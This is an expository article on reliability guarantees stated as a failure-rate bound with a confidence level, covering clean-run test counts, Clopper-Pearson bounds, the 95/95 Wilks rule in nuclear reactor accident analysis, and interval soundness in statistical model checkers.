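# Guarantees with two probabilities: a bound on the failure rate and the confidence in that bound

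## What a guarantee with two probabilities says

A guarantee with two probabilities describes how reliable a system is when nobody can check every situation it will meet. A typical example is "with 95% confidence, the system fails in at most 1% of cases". Engineers and regulators make such guarantees about nuclear reactors, mass-produced parts, robots, driverless cars and language models.

The 1% is a ceiling on the failure probability, the chance that the system fails on one new case from a stated distribution. The ceiling is usually written ε (epsilon). The true failure probability, p, is fixed but unknown. Testers can only run the system on a finite sample of cases, and a lucky sample can make a bad system look good. The symbol δ (delta) stands for the largest allowed chance that such a sample leads them to announce a ceiling below p. The confidence is 1 − δ, so 95% confidence means δ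 = 5%.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system goes through N independent tests and fails none of them. A system with failure probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p and all N with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. A tester therefore chooses N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

and announces "p is at most ε" only after a clean run. If the announcement would be false, a clean run has a probability below δ.

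Solving for N gives N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the two logarithms are −2.9957 and −0.01005. Their ratio is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 tests. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time passes 298 tests in a row with probability 5.004% and 299 with probability 4.954%.

A tester who already has N clean tests can solve the same relation for ε, which gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N). Industrial inspectors use this formula too, and it is the core of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), a standard for inspections that find no defects. In one of its examples, a machine that moulds plastic car components sometimes produces an incomplete one, and an inspector checks 400 parts a day. Under the standard, 400 parts without a defect give an upper bound of 0.746% on the defect rate at 95% confidence.

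For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so ε is close to ln(1/δ)/N. With δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three", ε ≈ 3/N. The rule always gives a higher bound than the exact formula. For 10 clean tests it gives 30%, where ASTM's table has 25.9%; for 1,000 it gives 0.3%, where the table has 0.2991%. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests, rather than 1,000.

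### When some tests fail

The general case, with k failures in N tests, goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. Their upper bound is the largest failure probability at which a result as good as the one observed, meaning k failures or fewer, would still have probability δ. At any higher failure probability so good a result would be rarer than δ, and the tester rules that value out. In symbols, the bound is the ε that solves

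Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(N−j) = δ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N tests fail. With k = 0 only the term (1 − ε)^N remains, and the formula for clean runs comes back.

*Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example in which an inspector takes twenty units from a production line and finds four defective. The observed defect rate is 20%, and the upper limit on the true rate is 40.1%. If 40.1% of all units were defective, a sample of twenty would have a 5% chance of containing four or fewer defective ones.

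NIST presents the 40.1% as the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval, with a 5% chance of error on each side. Taken alone, it is a 95% upper bound. The difference is easy to miss because statistical software usually leaves 2.5% on each side when asked for a "95% interval". After 299 clean tests, the upper end of that interval is 1.23%, while the one-sided 95% bound is just under 1%. Software computes these limits as quantiles of the beta distribution, using an identity set out in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). The one-sided bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

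One failure among the 299 tests raises the bound from 1% to 1.58%. To claim a 1% bound with one failure allowed, the tester needs 473 tests and must choose that number in advance. If a tester plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and then adds 174 more hoping for no further failures, the system gets two chances to pass. If its true failure probability is just above 1%, the chance of a false claim is about 7.6%, although the tester reports 5%.

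Under these rules the bound holds for every N and every p, with no large-sample approximation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, gives a short proof for the equivalent case of a lower limit on a success rate. The same argument works for failures. The bound falls below the true p only if the tester sees so few failures that a count that low or lower has probability less than δ under p. If k* is the largest such count, the bound is false exactly when the tester sees k* failures or fewer, and by the definition of k* this has probability less than δ.

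Because failures come in whole numbers, the chance of error is often well under δ. With 299 tests and δ = 5%, the lowest bound the method can produce is 0.997%, so for a system with p = 0.5% the bound is never wrong. For p = 1.2%, the bound is wrong only if no test fails, which has probability 2.7%. Statisticians still call the method "exact" because, as Scholz (2007) explains, the lowest probability of a true bound, over all possible values of p, equals the stated confidence.

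This caution makes intervals wider than they need to be on average, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* treats the choice between exact and approximate intervals as a trade-off. Some regulators insist on exact intervals. The case for them is strong when failures are rare, because the most familiar approximation, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, gives an upper limit of zero after any run without failures, however short.

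### Two random draws

Dietrich and her co-authors study simulated walking machines, and ask whether a machine that begins a step inside a certain region of states is still inside it when the step ends. Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, state their guarantee in a form that puts both probabilities on one line:

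P^N ( P(violation) > ε ) ≤ β.

Their β is the δ used above. The inner P is the probability over one new case, a single step from a randomly chosen starting state. The outer P^N is the probability over the N test cases from which the researchers computed ε.

If a thousand laboratories each receive a copy of a system with p = 1.2% and run 299 tests on it, about 27 will see no failure and announce a ceiling of 1%, which is false. The other 973 or so will see at least one failure and announce a ceiling of 1.58% or more, which is true. δ limits the share of laboratories that announce a false ceiling. It does not affect how often the copies fail, which is 1.2% of uses whatever a laboratory announces.

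δ = 5% is the chance that the sample gives a wrong ceiling on the failure rate, not the share of uses that will fail. The sample is drawn once, before the system goes into use, so a wrong ceiling stays wrong for every later use. Otherwise the ceiling holds for as long as neither the system nor the cases change. The chance that the ceiling is far too low is much smaller than δ. A system that fails 5% of the time would pass 299 tests in a row about twice in ten million attempts, and the same 299 clean tests support a bound of 1.53% at 99% confidence.

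The 95% is also not the probability that the system meets the bound, although this is probably the most common reading. Suppose that every system sent for testing has p = 1.2%. Then every claim of "at most 1%, with 95% confidence" is false. The method still works as advertised, because only 2.7% of the test runs are clean and lead to such a claim. If every system sent for testing had p = 0.1%, every such claim would be true. The buyer cannot tell from the test results alone which situation is real. Calculating the probability that this particular system meets the bound requires a prior, a distribution over failure probabilities that expresses what one believed before testing.

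Clopper and Pearson defined confidence by how often a prediction is correct "in the long run of statistical experience". ASTM's standard follows this reading in its list of terms, which defines confidence by the long-run proportion of correct intervals, with an explicit note that it does not apply to a particular interval. A page later, the standard describes confidence as the probability that the unknown parameter is no higher than the bound. This wording can be defended if the bound is random and the parameter is fixed, but few readers will take it that way once a number replaces the bound. *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes the slip from the first reading to the second as a seemingly innocuous switch in wording that makes the statement conditional on the interval at hand and no longer true in general.

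A system can also meet the bound without being what most people would call safe. With p = 1%, a system that handles a million cases can fail in about ten thousand of them, and the guarantee doesn't limit how serious those failures are.

### Assumptions

The test cases must be independent, because the derivation multiplies their probabilities. They must come from the same distribution as the cases in use, and that distribution must stay the same afterwards. The tester must recognise every failure.

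ASTM's standard gives a correction for the last assumption. If the inspector misses a share θ of failures and never raises a false alarm, a test appears to pass with probability 1 − ε + εθ. Replacing 1 − ε with this probability raises the number of tests required from 299 to 332 when the inspector misses one failure in ten, and to 598 when the inspector misses half. The correction works only if θ is constant and somebody has measured it.

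When a design is based on data, the sample used to test it must be separate from that data. Dietrich and colleagues compute their region of states by repeatedly sampling and refitting, and stop when the current sample gives a low enough ε. They then draw a fresh sample for the bound they report, because the stopping point depends on the earlier one. In one of their examples, the search could stop only when ε reached 1.03%, the lowest value possible with 2,000 samples and a one-in-a-billion chance of error. The fresh samples gave an average ε of 1.11% over ten trials.

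According to *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025), holding back data for a separate test sample tightens the bound but makes the design worse, because fewer data are left for it. The paper presents a method intended to use all the data for both design and testing.

### Origins and letters

Clopper and Pearson used a random sample to bound the share of a large population that has some characteristic. In 1941 the statistician S. S. Wilks took up the related question of how large a sample must be for limits computed from it to enclose a stated share of a population. Statisticians call these tolerance limits. Proschan (1952), in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, gives the example of a battery engineer who wants to be 95% confident that an interval around the average voltage of his sample includes at least 80% of all his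 batteries. If a failure is a battery outside the interval, ε is 20% and δ is 5%.

Computer science arrived at the same form through Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, which describes when a program that learns from random examples will be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Approximately correct" means an error rate of at most ε on new examples, and "probably" means with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples used for learning. The term has since spread to engineering. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles on verifying systems from data, without an explicit model, and lists PAC-style statistical guarantees as one of the three main categories of work.

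The notation differs between papers. In the table below, β is a share of the population in Murphy's *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (1948). It is the confidence in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, a work on reactor safety, and the chance of a false bound in Dietrich's paper. Only the size of β shows which meaning is intended. The reactor paper sets it to 0.95, and Dietrich's sets it to 10^−9. The other sources are *COIN* (2025), a paper on how often language models answer questions wrongly, and *What Are the Odds?* (2024), on checking models of random processes by simulation.

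| Field | Source | In place of ε | In place of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* | p_U | α |
| Quality control | ASTM | p_u | 1 − C, where C is the confidence |
| Tolerance limits | Murphy | 1 − β, where β is the share covered | 1 − α, where α is the confidence |
| Reactor safety | *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* | γ_U | 1 − β, where β is the confidence |
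| Learning theory | common usage | ε | δ |
| Language models | *COIN* | R̂, with the superscript "upper" | δ |
| AI agents | *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* | 1 − L̂, where L̂ is a lower limit on success | η |
| Control | Dietrich and colleagues | ε | β |
| Control | Paccagnan and colleagues | ε̄ | δ |
| Model checking | *What Are the Odds?* | the ends of an interval for a success probability | δ |

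## Reactor accident calculations: the 95/95 rule

If a large pipe breaks in the cooling system of a water-cooled nuclear reactor, coolant escapes and the fuel heats up until emergency systems refill the core. Engineers cannot test a reactor by breaking its pipes, so they simulate this loss-of-coolant accident with a computer program, called a code. The result they watch most closely is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that the metal tubes around the fuel reach.

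Under the 95/95 rule, this temperature must stay at or below 1200 °C with a probability of at least 95%, at a confidence of at least 95%. A failure is a simulated accident in which the temperature exceeds 1200 °C, and ε and δ are both 5%.

The code always produces the same temperature from the same inputs. Chance enters through the inputs, whose exact values nobody knows. Engineers give each uncertain input a range and a probability distribution. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, do this for 46 inputs to a model of a pressurised-water reactor, including the delay before emergency injection starts, which varies between 15 and 27 seconds. For each run, the computer draws a value for every input, and the code calculates one peak temperature from them.

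### From worst cases to probabilities

The US rule on emergency core cooling dates from 1974, when engineers had a limited understanding of how coolant behaves in a reactor accident. To compensate, regulators required unfavourable models, assumptions and input values. The analyst compared the resulting temperature with the limit. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, points out that people assumed this pessimism was sufficient but nobody quantified it.

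After years of experiments, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised the rule in the late 1980s. According to *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, plant operators could now use realistic, "best-estimate" methods if they quantified the uncertainty in the results. The revised rule required a high probability of meeting the limits but gave no number. An accompanying NRC guide, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), set the acceptable level at 95%.

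The 95% confidence has a different origin. The guide barely mentioned the error from running the code only a limited number of times. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, then began to use a statistical method that includes a confidence level. Mendizábal Sanz writes that regulators started to require a confidence level explicitly as this method spread.

Realistic calculations were also commercially attractive. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Westinghouse and others developed them from the mid-1990s partly to gain "analysis margin", the difference between the calculated temperature and the limit.

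US rules still require analysts to look for the most damaging size and location of the break, and to assume the single equipment failure that raises the temperature most. The 95% therefore applies to an accident that is already worse than a typical one.

### Fifty-nine runs

The 95th percentile is the temperature that 95% of runs would stay below if analysts could run the code an unlimited number of times. A design meets the 95% requirement if this percentile is below 1200 °C. A single run can take a lot of computing time, so analysts have to estimate the percentile from a small sample of runs.

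The method that GRS adopted comes from Wilks's work on tolerance limits, which answered a question from Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control. The analyst runs the code 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and takes the largest temperature as the limit. This limit is too low only if all 59 temperatures fall below the 95th percentile. Each of them does so with probability 0.95, and the runs are independent, so the probability of a limit that is too low is

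0.95^59 = 0.0485.

The largest of 59 results is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with probability 1 − 0.0485 = 95.15%. With 58 runs the probability is 94.90%, just short of the required 95%. If the largest result is below 1200 °C, the analyst accepts the design.

As a pass-or-fail test, this is the clean-run test with ε = δ = 5%. Wilks's method also gives a temperature, which shows how close the design came to the limit. The calculation works for any continuous distribution of temperatures, and the number of runs does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs.

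The runs do have to be independent, so GRS draws its inputs by simple random sampling. Yu and colleagues take the number 59 from Wilks's formula but draw their inputs by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values evenly across each input's range. Their runs are not independent, so the calculation above does not apply directly. They use them to find the most influential inputs rather than to set a limit.

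### The second or third largest result

An analyst who can afford more runs can discard the highest result and use the second largest. This limit is too low if at most one of the N runs exceeds the 95th percentile, which has probability

0.95^N + N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1).

The smallest N that brings this down to 5% is 93. Allowing two runs above the percentile adds another term, and the third largest result then needs at least 124 runs to be a valid limit.

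More runs usually give a lower limit. In an Idaho National Laboratory study, *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) compared Wilks's limits with the known 95th percentile of a normal distribution, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives their average limits and converts them to temperatures for an invented reactor with a mean of 900 °C and a standard deviation of 80 °C, where the true 95th percentile is 1032 °C. The last column, calculated from the binomial formula, gives the chance that a limit falls below even the 90th percentile.

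| Runs | Result used as the limit | Average limit, in standard deviations above the mean | Average limit for the invented reactor | Chance of a limit below the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | largest | 2.313 | 1085 °C | 0.20% |
| 93 | second largest | 2.115 | 1069 °C | 0.06% |
| 124 | third largest | 2.034 | 1063 °C | 0.02% |
| 153 | fourth largest | 1.989 | 1059 °C | 0.01% |

In every row, the limit has about a 5% chance of falling below the 95th percentile. The extra runs make the limit less pessimistic on average and serious underestimates rarer. Hallee and Metzroth recommend 153 runs for one of their laboratory's codes. They accept the remaining overshoot because an older method, which assumes a normal distribution, needed 1,200 runs.

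Kloos and Pointner (2016), in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, write that the number of runs must increase if a run exceeds 1200 °C. Adding 34 runs to the first 59 would give a poor design a second chance to pass, raising the risk of a false pass from 5% to 7.5%.

### Several outputs at once

Regulators also limit how much of the cladding may oxidise, both at the worst spot and across the whole core. The revised US rule did not make clear whether the high probability applied to each limit separately or to all of them together. Mendizábal Sanz recommends applying it jointly. If 95% of accidents meet all the limits, at least 95% meet each one, but the reverse does not hold, because different accidents may break different limits.

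Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, give an example with two correlated outputs and 100 runs. One run breaks the limit on the first output, and a different run breaks the limit on the second. Each output has 99 successes, which gives a lower bound of 95.3% on its success rate at 95% confidence, so each passes when tested separately. But only 98 runs meet both limits, which gives a lower bound of 93.8% on the joint success rate, so the design fails.

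The analyst needs more runs when limits on several outputs must all hold at once. On average, one accident in sixty exceeds the largest temperature among 59 runs. One in sixty also exceeds the largest oxidation value, and these may be different accidents. Abraham Wald extended Wilks's method to several outputs in 1943. Upper limits on two outputs require 93 runs and limits on three require 124, the same numbers as when the second or third largest value of a single output is used as its limit.

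An analyst who only has to show that a design meets the regulator's limits needs fewer runs. Mendizábal Sanz divides each output by its regulatory limit and keeps the largest ratio from each run. If this ratio is below 1, the run meets every limit. Because each run now gives a single number, Wilks's original method applies, and 59 runs with every ratio below 1 are enough for any number of outputs. Testing the outputs separately at a stricter level also works but takes more runs. If two outputs equally split the 5% allowed failure rate and the 5% allowed chance of wrongly accepting the design, each must meet a 97.5/97.5 requirement, which takes 146 runs with both outputs within their limits.

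### When someone repeats the analysis

Pál and Makai object that the limit is not repeatable. If two teams each run the code 59 times, the second team has a 50% chance of finding a higher limit than the first. They concede that this is true of any continuous random quantity, but they complain that analysts forget the limit is random and treat it as a property of the reactor. A regulator who checks an applicant's analysis may find a smaller margin half the time, even if neither side has made a mistake.

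To show how much the limit varies between samples, they replaced the code with a skewed (lognormal) distribution whose 95th percentile is 27.73. The largest value in their first sample of 59, which serves as the limit, was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples, whose limits ranged from 22.04 to 132.27. Only 234 of these were above 45, because 45 was already a high result for a sample of this size. About 940 of the 1,000 limits were above the true percentile, and the expected number was 952, give or take 14. The method therefore achieved its stated confidence, although some limits were more than four times the true value.

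Random variation between sets of runs can make a compliant design fail the test. If 1% of simulated accidents exceed 1200 °C, the design easily meets the 95% requirement, but at least one of 59 runs will exceed the limit about 45% of the time, and the design will fail.

Pál and Makai draw the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic. They invented a device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which break a safety limit, three of them severely. They tested it 100 times, with 59 runs each time. In 55 of the tests no run found an unsafe state, and only seven tests found a severe one. They count the 55 clean results as false conclusions that the device is safe. Under the 95/95 rule these conclusions are correct, because the rule allows up to 5% of states to be unsafe and only 1% of the device's states are. The experiment shows that 59 runs are too few to find rare dangerous states. With 458 runs,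 the number they used for a 99/99 requirement, only one test in 100 found no unsafe state.

As a replacement, they propose counting the runs that stay within the limit and applying a version of Clopper and Pearson's method to the count. This handles several outputs directly, but for a single output it gives the same decision as Wilks's method. With 100 runs, they require at least 99 successes, which is equivalent to Wilks's requirement that the second largest result be below the limit. The count also varies from sample to sample, as the largest temperature does.

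Mendizábal Sanz agrees that Wilks's limits vary more than those of other methods, but sees this as an advantage for a regulator. The larger spread tends to bring the calculated temperature closer to the 1200 °C limit, so the applicant has to leave more margin. Mendizábal Sanz argues more generally that a regulator may prefer a less precise method because it adds safety margin. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a paper on loss-of-coolant analysis, also defends methods like Wilks's as a robust way to provide assurance.

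The average limits in the table support this reply, since the largest of 59 results is well above the true percentile on average. But the margin varies by chance. In about one analysis in twenty, the largest result falls below the true percentile, and a poor design is most likely to pass in those analyses. A regulator who cares about large errors gets better protection from 124 runs than from 59, even though the average limit is lower with 124.

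### What the 95% probability covers

Some inputs, such as the temperature of the emergency water, vary from one accident to the next, and engineers call the resulting uncertainty "aleatory". Others, such as a coefficient in a heat transfer formula, have a fixed value that nobody knows exactly, and engineers call this uncertainty "epistemic". In the GRS method, as Kloos and Pointner describe it, the distributions express the state of knowledge about each input, and the computer samples all of them together. The 95% is then a share of the combined distribution.

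This changes what the probability means. Suppose a design stays below 1200 °C in every accident unless one unknown coefficient has an unfavourable value, in which case it always exceeds that limit. If engineers give the unfavourable values a probability of 4%, the design meets the 95% requirement. In reality, either all such accidents would exceed the limit or none would. The 4% measures the engineers' uncertainty about the coefficient, not the fraction of accidents that would exceed the limit.

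Analysts could separate the two kinds of uncertainty by fixing the unknown constants, varying everything else, and repeating the calculations for other values of the constants, but this would take many more runs. The 95% confidence does not separate them, because it covers only the chance of an unlucky draw of 59 runs. An unlimited number of runs would remove that uncertainty but not the engineers' doubt about the coefficient.

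Kloos and Pointner sort inputs differently, into global ones that affect the whole reactor and ones specific to a fuel rod. German analysts traditionally apply the rule to a single "penalised" rod, whose power they set to an unfavourable level. Germany's advisory commission on reactor safety suggested a more realistic analysis because experts disagreed about whether this rod is the hottest. Kloos and Pointner therefore simulate all the high-power rods, about 2,900 in their reactor. Their model handles 17 rods at a time, so each of the 59 runs becomes 171, for a total of 10,089 runs of the code.

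They consider this impracticable and use a weaker criterion from the commission, which allows one rod to exceed 1200 °C. If rods overheat independently, the number of overheated rods roughly follows a Poisson distribution. When the chance of no overheated rod is 70%, the chance of at most one is about 95%, so it is enough to show that the first chance is at least 70%. Nine runs with no overheated rod show this at 95% confidence, because 1 − 0.7^9 = 96%. The total falls to 1,539 runs of the code.

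The weak point is the assumption that the rods are independent. In the sampling plan, all the rods in a run share the same global inputs, so an unfavourable value for the decay heat, for example, would make them all hotter. Suppose that several rods overheat in a quarter of runs and none in the others. The chance of at most one overheated rod is then only 75%, well below the required 95%. Yet there is a 7.5% chance that no rod overheats in any of nine runs, so the design would pass more often than the stated 5%.

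The probability also depends on how the analysis treats equipment failures. Yu and colleagues simulate a small break under different states of the emergency injection system and weight each state by its probability. If only the low-pressure pumps work, the temperature has an 83% probability of staying below the study's limit. This state has a probability of 0.12%, so the overall probability of staying below the limit is 99.98%. The design would therefore fail a 95% requirement applied to this state alone but pass one applied to the average over all the states.

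### Errors in the code

The 59 runs cannot reveal an error that affects every run. Mendizábal Sanz writes the true temperature as the code's result plus a discrepancy that depends on the inputs. Analysts can treat part of this discrepancy as an uncertain input, as Kloos and Pointner do with parameters for heat transfer, friction and numerical convergence. If the code omits a physical effect, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong percentile.

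The division of the reactor into cells is one source of such error. With large cells, a code averages over a wide area and can miss a local hot spot. This error would be very hard to describe with a probability distribution, so engineers usually choose a division that makes the calculated temperature somewhat too high. Yu and colleagues instead lower the temperature limit from 1200 °C to 600 °C, because their code cannot resolve local peaks. Both corrections rest on judgement, and neither 95% figure applies to them.

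Engineers also decide which inputs to vary. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) describes calculations with ATHLET, a widely used accident code, in which seemingly unimportant inputs, such as wall roughness, considerably affected water levels. An analyst who held such an input fixed would get too narrow a distribution, and the limit could be too low even with a perfect code.

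The distributions usually come from engineering judgement. Sermer, Weaver and colleagues, in *Using Statistical Inference for Decision Making in Best Estimate Analyses*, use a reactor's operating history as a natural random sample instead of postulating distributions. Such records can show a reactor's state on ordinary days, but engineers still depend on experiments to learn how steam and water behave after a large break.

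## Statistical model checkers: an error margin in place of a failure bound

A reactor code always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but in other simulations chance is part of the model. For example, when two wireless stations send at the same moment and their messages collide, each waits a random time before trying again. Computer scientists describe such a system as a set of states, with probabilities for moving between them, and ask how likely a run is to have some property, such as a message arriving too late.

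To compute the exact probability that a run has a property, a program called a model checker must cover every state, and one standard test model has about 17 billion states. Statistical model checking estimates the probability instead. The program simulates N runs, keeping only the current state in memory, and reports the share of runs that have the property, with an interval around that estimate.

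### What ε means here

In the reactor rule, ε was a ceiling on the failure probability. In statistical model checking, ε is usually an error margin, the distance by which the estimate may miss the true value. The documentation of UPPAAL, a widely used model checker, gives the example "0.5 ± 0.05 (95% CI)", with ε = 0.05 and a risk of 0.05, which is δ. If p̂ is the estimate and p the true probability, the guarantee is

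P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ δ.

This formula does not limit p. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, results of 40% and 0.2% satisfy the guarantee equally well.

Suppose a tool estimates a failure rate of 0.2% with a margin of 1% at 95% confidence. The true rate may lie anywhere from 0 to 1.2%, so the output supports a bound of 1.2%. An engineer who mistakes the margin ε for the bound would wrongly report 1%, and one who mistakes the estimate for the bound would wrongly report 0.2%.

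### How many runs a margin takes

Many tools choose the number of runs with an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959. It limits the chance that the estimate is too high by ε or more:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²).

The same limit holds for estimates that are too low. If each kind of error may have probability δ/2, then

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the calculation is ln 40 / 0.0002, or 3.689 / 0.0002, which gives 18,445 runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. Hoeffding later extended the inequality to other bounded quantities, and many authors name it after him.

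Okamoto's formula has to work for every p, and it assumes nothing about the distribution except that each run counts as 0 or 1. Clopper and Pearson's interval uses the exact binomial probabilities and needs fewer runs. *What Are the Odds?* shows that this interval is widest when half the runs fail, so a tester can calculate in advance how many runs the worst case needs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives that number as 9,701 for the same margin and confidence, a little over half of Okamoto's number.

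The saving is much larger when failures are rare. In 18,445 runs, a failure rate of 0.2% means 37 failures. Okamoto's margin is 1% whatever the count, so the interval runs from 0 to 1.2%. Clopper and Pearson's 95% interval for the same 37 failures runs from 0.14% to 0.28%. Even 9,701 runs with 19 failures give an interval from 0.12% to 0.31%. An engineer who has only the printed estimate and margin therefore can't get a bound below 1.2%. With the failure count, the bound is less than a quarter of that.

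The same waste occurs when a design never fails. To support a 1% ceiling on the failure rate at 95% confidence, a tester needs 14,979 clean runs with Okamoto's inequality, even in its one-sided form, but only 299 with the clean-run formula.

### From an interval to a verdict

An engineer often wants to know only whether the failure probability is at most some limit. Budde and colleagues turn any valid interval into a test with three possible answers:

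- yes, if the upper end of the interval is at or below the limit
- no, if the lower end is at or above the limit
- unknown, if the limit lies inside the interval

With a limit of 1%, the interval from 0 to 1.2% gives "unknown", and the interval from 0.12% to 0.31% gives "yes". Dropping "unknown", as many engineers would like to do, would make the tool's yes or no a guess when the true value lies close to the limit.

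The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, handles such cases differently. After each run it compares how well the results fit two failure probabilities, one just above the limit and one just below it, and it stops when the evidence strongly favours one of them. The tester must first choose an indifference region, a band around the limit in which either answer is acceptable. If the limit is 1% and the band runs from 0.5% to 1.5%, a "yes" supports a ceiling of 1.5%, not 1%, because the test keeps the chance of a wrong "yes" within the chosen level only when the true failure probability is 1.5% or higher. With error rates of 5%, a system that fails in 1.1% of runs passes about a quarter of the time.

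### Nominal and actual coverage

The confidence that a tool prints beside its interval is the nominal coverage. The actual coverage is how often the interval contains the true value p over repeated samples. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its actual coverage is at least the nominal coverage for every possible p. When the number of runs N is fixed, this can be checked by calculation. The actual coverage for a given p is the sum of the probabilities of all success counts from 0 to N whose intervals contain p.

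The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails this check. It relies on the average over many runs roughly following a normal distribution, which can take a very large number of runs if failures are rare.

Budde and colleagues give an example in which a run earns a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing, so the expected reward is 1. They repeatedly simulated 500 runs and computed a nominal 95% confidence interval, which contained the true value only about 39% of the time. This is because a sample of 500 runs has a 60.6% chance (0.999^500) of containing no reward, in which case the interval shrinks to the single point 0. The same happens after any series of tests without a failure.

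Dividing the rewards by 1,000 turns the example into an estimate of a failure probability of 0.1%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 500 runs without a failure extends up to 0.74%, so it contains the true value of 0.1%.

The Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals are better approximations, but they reach the nominal coverage only on average over all values of p. A tester has one system with one p, and good coverage at p = 30% does not help if that system fails once in a thousand runs. Budde and colleagues therefore reject these intervals for guarantees. Even a corrected version of Wilson's interval falls short of the nominal coverage at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1, and a good system's failure probability is close to 0.

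Okamoto's method errs on the safe side. In an extended version of the paper, the researchers computed its actual coverage for 50 runs at a nominal 90% and found it was above 98% throughout. The extra runs the method needs produce this excess confidence.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Runs of a complicated model can be slow, and nobody knows in advance how many a system will need. Many tools therefore compute an interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough. Chow and Robbins (1965) studied this rule for the normal interval and showed that its coverage approaches the nominal level as the target margin shrinks to zero. This result does not guarantee the coverage at any margin that people use in practice.

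Using a sound interval does not fix the stopping rule. Suppose the true failure probability is 10%, and a tool recomputes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval after each run and stops when the interval is at most 10 percentage points wide. With probability 2.25%, the first 36 runs are clean, and the tool stops and reports an interval from 0 to 9.7%, which excludes the true value. With probability 1.35%, exactly one of the first 36 runs fails and the next 18 are clean, and the tool stops at run 54 with an upper end of 9.9%, which also excludes the true value.

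The upper end is therefore too low in 3.6% of cases, although the method allows 2.5% on that side. The procedure has a second opportunity for error, as it does when a tester adds runs after a failure.

The errors also tend to be underestimates of the failure rate, which are the harmful kind for someone who wants an upper bound on failures. Clopper and Pearson's interval is narrower when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, so a lucky series of runs without failures ends the test early, while an ordinary series with a few failures continues.

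Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) give a more general argument in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. If the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of runs N grows, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the estimate will, with probability one, eventually differ from the true value by more than the margin. Anyone who can choose freely when to stop can therefore end with an interval that excludes the true value. A tool that waits for a narrow interval is much less likely to end with such an interval, since its stopping rule doesn't use the true value. Still, the argument shows that validity at each fixed N doesn't guarantee validity when N depends on the results.

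### What the tools do

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers, using the papers that describe the tools. For five tools, they also tested a current version or read its documentation. The table gives the defaults for estimating probabilities. "Repeated" means that the tool recomputes the interval during sampling and stops when the interval is narrow enough.

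| Tool | User sets the number of runs | Tool stops at a given margin |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | not available |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | repeated normal interval |
| FIG | Wilson | repeated Student's t |
| HYPEG | not available | repeated Student's t |
| modes, before the study | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeStA | not available | repeated normal interval |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
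| PRISM | Student's t | repeated Student's t |
| SBIP | normal interval | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | not available | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | repeated Clopper-Pearson |

Five of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs use a sound method. When the tool stops by itself, only two of ten do, and both use Okamoto's inequality, which requires more runs than necessary. The Student's t interval is slightly wider than the normal interval for small samples, but it also shrinks to a point when all runs agree.

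The count of two in ten is a little strict because it excludes modes and SMC Storm. Both use Chen's method, a refinement of Okamoto's. It has no complete proof, but Budde and colleagues found no case in which its coverage fell below the nominal level. The other six tools use methods with known failures.

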